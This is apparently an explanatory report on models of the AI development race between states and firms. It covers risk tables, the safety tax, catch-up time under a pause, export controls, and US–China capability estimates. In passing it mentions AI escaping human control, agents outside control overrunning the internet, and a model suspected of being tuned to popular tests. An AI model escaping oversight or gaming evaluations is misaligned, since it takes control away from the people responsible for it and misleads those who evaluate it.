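To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters and the less a team gains by taking fewer precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when the maximum is 2, calculated from their formulas.

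| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all these cases. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two of five teams will probably be closer in capability than the only two teams in a race. Information also raises the risk, because a team that knows where it stands can tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

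Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and five teams are less likely than two to be all weak. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Openness can also lower the risk when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and enmity of 0.2, the risk falls from 72 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 35 per cent when both capabilities are public.

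*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a race with more competitors is more dangerous. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI does them more harm than good on average. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another, so it may as well try to win.

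The number of firms also determines whether restricting their resources helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But in a race with few firms it can also make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, because the firms can spend more on safety as well. A government that rationed compute in such a race could make the race more dangerous. The model is also more favorable to unilateral caution than the two-team race, since a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

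All the risks in the table rest on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that the outcome depends on both skill and luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage almost guarantees victory. By their formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 per cent at 6 and 98 per cent at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety.

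Luck also changes the effect of openness. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. In less decisive races, where luck matters more, openness is safer because a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing, while a state that only suspects this may gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as an example of such a gamble. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

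Because it is hard to say how decisive the race for advanced AI is, the model cannot show whether the United States and China should reveal their progress to each other. It does give a reason to be careful with predictions of victory, since a government that wrongly believes the next small advance will decide the race will give up safety for very little.

Two further results make the cautious state's position look worse. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing state's AI might also escape control. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, both states generally become less careful, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions while the outcome depends partly on the other's. They also consider a state that is less concerned about disasters than its rival, as they suggest autocracies may be. The more careful state then chooses less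 safety than it would against a rival like itself, so a less cautious competitor adds to the danger even if it loses.

### When a follower takes more risk

In both of these models, a close race is the most dangerous kind if everyone knows who is ahead and by how much. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous. Their model runs over many periods, and both states learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The first state to deploy successfully wins, and a disaster harms both states.

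In one example, a state that deploys a system at the limit of its knowledge has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 per cent if it deploys something one step below that limit. A follower that gambles on its best system therefore runs the 11 per cent risk. Catching up with the leader first would make the race safer in this case, because the follower could then deploy an equally capable system at a risk of 1 per cent.

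The follower rushes to deploy its less advanced system only if enmity is high and that system has a decent chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the system is too weak to win, the follower waits and becomes dangerous later, when it has caught up and has something worth deploying. The follower to worry about is clearly behind but still able to win by taking a risk. The leader may respond by rushing as well, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

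Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may work better for a cautious leader than either helping its competitor catch up or pulling so far ahead that the competitor gives up. They warn against reading their results as general support for either of those strategies. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, while nearly every other factor can raise or lower it. The model does not estimate how many months a follower would need to catch up.

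### When regulation helps and when it harms

These models assume that each competitor works out its best response to the others. Evolutionary models make the simpler assumption that competitors copy whatever has worked for others. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use an evolutionary model to ask when a government should intervene.

In one model of an AI race, teams that ignore safety move faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The race is short, so the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. The model counts winnings per round, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to a team that reaches it 1.5 times as fast. The average team does better when all teams ignore safety than when none do if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1. This holds when the risk of a setback is below about 33 per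 cent.

Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and it gets there 1.5 times as fast. Safe behaviour therefore does better, and so spreads, only if 4.5 × (1 − risk) is less than 1, which means the risk must be above about 78 per cent.

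Regulation is useful between the two thresholds, 33 and 78 per cent, where teams would be better off if all were safe but drift towards being unsafe. Above 78 per cent, teams choose safety without regulation. Below 33 per cent, a safety rule lowers their average winnings, which is what Han and colleagues mean when they say that regulation can do harm.

For advanced AI, the lower threshold is far too high. The model counts only the competitors' welfare, and its basic version puts the whole risk on the team that ignored safety. Han and colleagues report similar results when the competitors share the risk, but that version still leaves out people outside the race. A government that cared about its public would want rules to apply well below a 33 per cent chance of disaster. The model does usefully explain how teams can end up unsafe, against their own interests, just by imitating winners.

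When the prize is far off and teams depend on income earned along the way, they may instead be more careful than is good for them. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging some risks in that case. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behaviour when a few well-connected teams competed with many others than when all teams had similar connections. That may be relevant to an industry of many companies, but two rival states do not form such a network.

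A government could subsidise the developers that care most about safety instead of restraining every developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies do not reliably make a race safer if those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

### An experiment with human players

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

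In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize equally. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

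When the risk was highest, two players who raced by always choosing Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with about 59 each if both always chose Safe. Participants still often chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People in the 90 per cent group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60 per cent group. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group to test whether a much lower risk would produce a clearer difference.

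The paper takes its title from exploratory results, meaning patterns that were not predicted in advance. The clearest was that participants reacted to their opponent's moves. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had played Unsafe as if the opponent had played Safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In one of the two most detailed analyses, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter after a round in which both players chose Safe. In the other, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe.

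Since every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour rivalry caused. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more each round. An opponent's last move was also partly a response to the participant's own earlier moves, so a link between that move and the participant's next choice does not prove that one caused the other.

States differ from these players in ways that could matter a great deal. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a government that deploys dangerous AI endangers its own citizens and those of other countries. Participants also saw each other's moves exactly, while governments depend on intelligence that may be wrong. And governments can negotiate, but the players could not. Still, the experiment shows that people who don't especially enjoy risk can end up racing, and that many of them seem to copy what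 their opponents do. If officials react similarly, a state that wrongly believes its rival has dropped its precautions may drop its own.

### How much speed safety costs

The race models all assume a safety tax, and the larger it is, the more a team gains by skimping on safety. Researchers usually measure this tax as the drop in an AI model's score on general tests after safety training, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026).

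Some studies find that safety training reduces a model's general abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey reports that known remedies reduce such losses but do not quite eliminate them, and it defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes.

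Newer results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong. The training method in *QA-LIGN* (2025) made a model safer while raising its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 4.09 per cent over a version without safety training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers supplemented a model's initial training data with artificial text designed to improve alignment, which had a marginal effect on general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how developers test models, concludes that studies of the tax measure different things and do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss.

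Test scores, however, don't measure the time and compute that safety work takes, which matter most in a race. Safety work takes both even if safety training doesn't damage a model's abilities. Gan's example of an 11 per cent slowdown only illustrates how large this burden might be.

Alignment work can also improve a product, as training with human feedback does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies that can check what their AI systems do to gain a similar advantage. They argue that as AI takes over longer tasks and makes work cheap, trustworthy work becomes scarce, so customers will pay for checking. But they also expect companies to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, because the company keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure either effect.

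Rivalry may raise spending on alignment work that customers will pay for, but it puts at risk work that takes time and has no buyer, such as long tests for rare but catastrophic behaviour or research on systems that don't yet exist.

### Sharing safety research with a rival

If a race leads developers to skip safety work that takes time, a cautious state could try to develop faster safety methods and share them with its competitor. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are simple and do little harm to performance.

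In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing how much safety slows teams down never makes things worse. Suppose new methods halve the slowdown, so that full safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole point. To close a lead of 0.2, the follower now has to cut its safety 0.4 below the leader's rather than 0.2. At enmity 0.5, the leader doubles its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 while giving up only as much speed as before.

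Real developers might use some of the saving to move faster. Economists call this risk compensation, where people take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. For example, a developer might choose to release a modest system with a 5 per cent chance of disaster over a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. If a safety breakthrough then halved the powerful system's risk to 10 per cent, the developer might find that acceptable and release it instead, doubling the risk to the world from 5 to 10 per cent.

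Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can also raise the danger in a race between states. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states at first hold back their most powerful system if deploying it carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, they deploy it at every stage of the race. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

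Such a complete reversal is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which explains a closely related model, calls it highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. More often, faster or riskier deployment would cancel part of the benefit, or all of it if competition is fierce.

A safety breakthrough still reduces risk if developers have no riskier option to switch to. If the developer in the example had been releasing the powerful system all along, the breakthrough would have cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. A large enough improvement also reduces risk whatever the developer does. If the breakthrough had cut the powerful system's risk to 2 per cent, the world would have been safer even after the developer switched to it.

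Sharing safety research may do the most good when enmity between rivals is high. In Stafford and colleagues' model, high enmity makes states deploy their most powerful systems even when these are dangerous, so making those systems safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. When rivals are still holding back from deploying such systems, small safety improvements are more likely to increase the total risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that in that case, researchers might wait until they can make a powerful system much safer, or make a weaker one safe enough to be an attractive substitute.

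A leader could also offer to share some discoveries if the follower gives up another kind of technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, and find that it can sometimes hold without an outside authority to punish cheating.

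## How long a cautious leader can slow down before it is overtaken

A government deciding whether to slow its developers needs to know how many months it can do so before it is overtaken. The race models described so far don't estimate this, but Gan's model, the source of the earlier example of an 11 per cent slowdown, tracks a leader and a follower month by month.

### Gap, lead and catch-up time

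The capability gap is how much more the leader's best system can do than the follower's. The lead is the time since the leader had the capability the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt before the follower matched it. The lead and the catch-up time differ whenever the follower's rate of progress depends on the leader, though people often quote the lead as if it were the catch-up time.

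Gan measures capability on an index. At 0, AI automates the engineering work of building AI, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of the index in the last three months, because better models speed up research. A gap that takes the leader six months to cover at the start would take about eleven days at the average pace of those last three months. A government that watches only the gap on the index may therefore badly misjudge how far ahead it is in time.

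### Why a six-month lead can give twelve months

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount each month. Diffusion, meaning progress that comes from knowledge developed by the leader, adds a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the leader halts and the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T∗ = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

where T∗ is the catch-up time in months, G is the capability gap when the leader halts, *a* is what the follower's own research adds each month, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

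Suppose the leader halts when it is 100 units ahead. The follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so the follower starts at 16.7 units a month. If both were advancing at that speed before the halt, the leader was six months ahead. The follower takes twelve months to close the gap, rather than the six it would need at its starting speed, because diffusion weakens as there is less left to learn from the leader. Six months after the halt, the follower still has 31 units to go and has slowed to 7.5 units a month.

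The twelve months are an assumption taken from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit those estimates. In his full model, where the follower's research also speeds up over time, diffusion has to close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The 81 per cent is implied by the model, and nobody has measured it.

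The leader would have much less time if diffusion supplied a smaller share of the follower's progress. With a share of 41 per cent and the same six-month lead, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. With no diffusion, it would catch up in 6.0 months.

Compute gives a rough way to judge which figure is plausible. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. In the 41 per cent case, it produces as much as about 18 per cent would. If Chinese developers could do that much on their own, a twelve-month American halt would be far too long.

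### How slow is too slow

A leader can slow down without halting. If it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it, because diffusion narrows the gap but cannot put the follower ahead. If the leader advances more slowly than that, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes first.

In the example with a gap of 100 units, the threshold is 3.4 units a month. A leader moving at 2 units a month loses its lead after about 18 months, only six months later than if it had halted. A leader moving at 6 units a month, a little over a third of its original pace, stays ahead indefinitely. But the gap shrinks towards 20 units and the catch-up time falls towards four months, which leaves the leader much less time to react if something goes wrong.

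In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace when both have the same capability. Because pace depends on the square root of compute, the leader can match this by putting about 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. A leader that puts 0.5 per cent into capability research and 25 per cent into safety falls below that threshold, and the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

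In those figures, the leader needs little compute to stay ahead because the follower's own research is so slow. If the follower's own research ran at 42 per cent of the leader's pace, as in the case where diffusion supplies 41 per cent of its progress, the leader would need to keep about 9 per cent of its compute on capability research.

### When a domestic rule raises global risk

A rule that keeps the leader ahead may not make the world safer. Gan also estimates the chance of catastrophe, which rises with capability and the speed of progress and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. He assumes the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. In his main version, the danger ends when either state reaches the top of the index, for example because the winner then neutralises the other's AI.

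The table shows the chance of catastrophe when the follower races and the leader adopts different rules. The second and third columns split the first by whose AI causes the catastrophe, though in some rows their sum is off by a point because of rounding. The last column shows the chance if the danger continues until both states have reached the top.

| Rule for the leader | Total risk | From the leader | From the follower | Total if both states finish |
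|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

With no rival, the monthly limit would cut the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule on older models would cut it to 68 per cent. If a follower is racing, both rules raise the total risk above that of an unrestrained race. They slow the leader mainly at the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, though it never overtakes, and it then has equally powerful AI but less safety knowledge.

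The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down late for some of the same reasons. It argues that haste is most dangerous late in development, when more capable AI can also help with safety research. It proposed a limit on risk and a minimum age, in months, for models that do AI research. Gan's result is a serious objection to either rule if the rule is fixed. But the AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated, and Gan did not test a limit that adjusts this way.

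Spreading the delay over the whole period does better in the model, as does pausing at the start. Moving compute from customers to safety work also helps, and it doesn't slow the leader. But these benefits depend heavily on what happens after one side wins, as the last column shows. If the follower continues to the highest level of capability, the twelve-month pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

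The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months of development and the 75 per cent risk "for the sake of example", and Gan calls his inputs illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is useful for showing that a rule that protects a state from its own AI can expose it to a competitor's.

### How far behind China is

Most 2026 estimates of the American lead fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. The model had looked stronger in DeepSeek's own tests, as The Decoder noted in *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

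In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a comparison of web-design coding. Several assessments suggested a smaller change than the Axios (2026) headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to do well on popular tests at the expense of other tasks. British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the newest leading models on cybersecurity tasks.

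Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

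A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, a lag of four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored about 152, so 8 points is only about 5 per cent of its score. The percentages also come from different tests, and differences on any test shrink once the best models get nearly everything right.

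The lead seems to be shrinking. The Decoder reports that British government testers put downloadable models, many of them Chinese, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Mowshowitz adds that more progress now happens each month than before. The lead in months can therefore fall while the capability gap stays the same or grows.

CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use has a larger lead than the comparison shows. Such tests also cannot measure how long China would take to catch up if the leader stopped, because no leading American company has stopped long enough for anyone to observe how fast China would then advance.

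The difference in compute is harder to measure, because a count of chips by country would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American developers rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese firms work more efficiently and may give up some performance.

### How a follower learns from a leader

Published research is the simplest route, because once a developer describes a better way to train a model, a rival can use it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, in which a developer can ask a rival's stronger model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. Mowshowitz judges Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does worse on cyberattacks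 than on popular tests.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can run and modify the models. Moonshot planned to do so with Kimi K3, so AI can also spread this way from China to the United States. A spy who steals unpublished weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to stop a determined state from stealing them.

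Renting chips gives the follower more compute rather than the leader's knowledge, so in Gan's model it increases the follower's own research, which doesn't fade as the follower catches up.

A leader that slows down gives its competitors less to copy, since it has fewer discoveries to publish and weaker models for them to distil. It can also sell access to its best model more selectively or keep the model private, but either choice reduces its revenue.

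### What export controls can buy

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In Gan's terms, these controls are meant to lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research. Cutting the follower's research speed by 25 per cent lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, this would require cutting the follower's research compute by about 44 per cent. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. But small cuts of the same percentage in research speed or diffusion have about the same effect, and Gan does not estimate which would cost less.

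Chinese developers could get around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres.

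Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. That forecast combines the effects of the export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so it does not isolate the effect of the remote-access rule.

Anthropic wants the United States to tighten the controls further. It argues that democracies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from their difficulties, though that does not make its argument wrong.

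China narrowed the gap while the controls were in force. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the difference between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". Sceptics can cite this against the controls, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because China might have caught up sooner without them. It does show that the controls have not been enough to preserve a comfortable lead.

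Other critics would rather sell China the chips, to keep it dependent on American technology. *Early US policy priorities for AGI* by the AI Futures Project lists this among the competing strategies. If China can buy good foreign chips, it has less reason to build its own, and the United States could still cut off supplies in an emergency. But chips already delivered would keep working after a cut-off, and by then would have sped up the research that the controls are supposed to slow.

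Controls could also increase enmity, which makes leaders less careful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Controls therefore help a cautious leader only if the extra time they provide outweighs the hostility they cause.

### Spending a lead on safety

A state might try to race ahead now and slow down once it has time to spare. This plan appeals to people who worry about both China and losing control of AI, because it seems to let them put off choosing between the two concerns.

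Diffusion makes racing ahead less effective, because a wider gap gives the follower more to learn. In the example, doubling the gap from 100 units to 200 extends the catch-up time only from 12 months to about 16. Racing ahead also creates more powerful models for a rival to steal. The AI Futures Project warns that China could obtain superhuman AI right after American companies develop it. Slowing capability research while urgently improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

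Slowing down later has advantages too, since researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone. If both are right, a unilateral slowdown would provide about a year, the low end of Amodei's range, and only if the United States used up nearly all of its lead.

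How developers use the time matters as much as how much they have. In the main version of Gan's model, a twelve-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent if the leader moves its research compute into safety. If the leader uses all its compute to serve customers, the risk falls only to 71 per cent. The best time to pause is also uncertain. It is at the start if development would take 18 months at full speed, but almost 15 months in if development would take 36.

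Gan assumes that the leader keeps adding chips during a pause, so its research would restart after a year at twice the previous speed. This would help the leader defend its position, but it could also make the period after the pause more dangerous.

There is little reason so far to expect a leader to slow down much unless something forces it to. In November 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also disclosed a delay in training. These are real sacrifices if his account is accurate. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also says that progress across the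 industry has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026. American companies were ahead throughout that time, yet safety took up only a small share of Anthropic's research compute in July.

A single company can hardly use its country's lead to slow down. If Anthropic slows down by itself, it loses ground to OpenAI and Google long before it loses ground to China. Amodei therefore wants democratic governments to help their companies slow down together. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

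Political leaders have been less willing to slow down. According to Axios, American policymakers before Kimi K3 took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. They did not use that lead to require a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump objected on similar grounds.

A government that doubted it would stay cautious could write restraint into law while it was ahead. The law could slow developers when the catch-up time is long and loosen as that time shortens, much as the AI Futures Project proposes for its risk limit. Officials would need a reliable estimate of the catch-up time, and they would have to keep enough of their lead to detect a surge by the follower and let their own developers speed up again.

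## Whether racing serves a state's interest

A leading state that could delay for a year without losing its lead may still refuse to. Many people in Washington and the AI industry think a state should race whenever its rival does, because a state that holds back still faces the risk of an AI disaster and also loses the race. Whether they are right depends on what the winner gains and on whether one state's restraint makes a disaster less likely.

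### The case for racing

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". The same year Amodei urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman quote both men as advocates of an American-led effort to build superintelligence first. They saw this view gaining influence in American politics, citing a congressional commission on China that recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

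Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds the political argument that autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse, but AI might do the work without them. The paper's second example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model this strong, *2028* argues, the Chinese government would have had it before anyone else. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

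People who worry about losing control of AI can also want a lead. Amodei told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that if two countries were level at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing forward, whereas a country well ahead would have room to be careful. Aschenbrenner made the same point when he wrote of using up part of a lead to get safety right.

The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance". In September 2026 Trump said that winning would itself help address AI's risks, according to Superville and Tang. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. A day later he again insisted that the United States must keep its lead, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, which had warned of handing China an advantage, also objected that a unilateral moratorium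 would delay innovation and empower bureaucracies.

Amodei's position has changed. In September he called for a slowdown and warned that AI agents outside human control might overrun the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, which is compatible with a slowdown if the leader uses its lead to work on safety.

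### Why a decisive prize makes racing dangerous

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should fear a race.

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a stronger enemy by threatening to destroy one of its cities. AI would therefore be decisive only if it neutralised this deterrent and improved too suddenly for rivals to keep pace. But a state that expects its rival to make such a leap has a strong reason to attack first, perhaps by bombing the rival's data centres or sabotaging them with a cyberattack.

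The racing state could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the second premise. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be hard given the size of the data centres. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be close and the state could not count on winning.

The same sudden leap would make AI hard to control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. Even if its makers kept control, they might gain more power at home than courts and elections could check, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the two states are in a trust dilemma.

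The threat of war is the most doubtful part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they don't rule out such an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

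Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that put the chance at one in a thousand could accept both of their premises and still decide to race. Knowing when the danger outweighs the benefit of winning requires numerical estimates of both.

### Four outcomes

The May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues has two states, a leader and a follower, and each either races or pauses. The winner's AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states if the winner raced, and no such risk if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent loosely on surveys, including one in which at least 38 per cent of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent or greater chance of a disaster on that scale.

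A state that pauses gives up some speed to take every precaution, but it can still win. The word "pause" is therefore slightly misleading, since such a state is more like a very careful developer than one that has stopped.

Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
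- The cost of catastrophe is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A cost of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty is how much the result depends on luck.

When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty))

where e is about 2.718. With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. A state that races against a paused rival gains 0.15 in capability. If only the follower races, the gap therefore shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's chance falls to 62 per cent.

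The table shows how harmful a catastrophe has to be for each outcome, calculated from the model's formulas with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Trust decides | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
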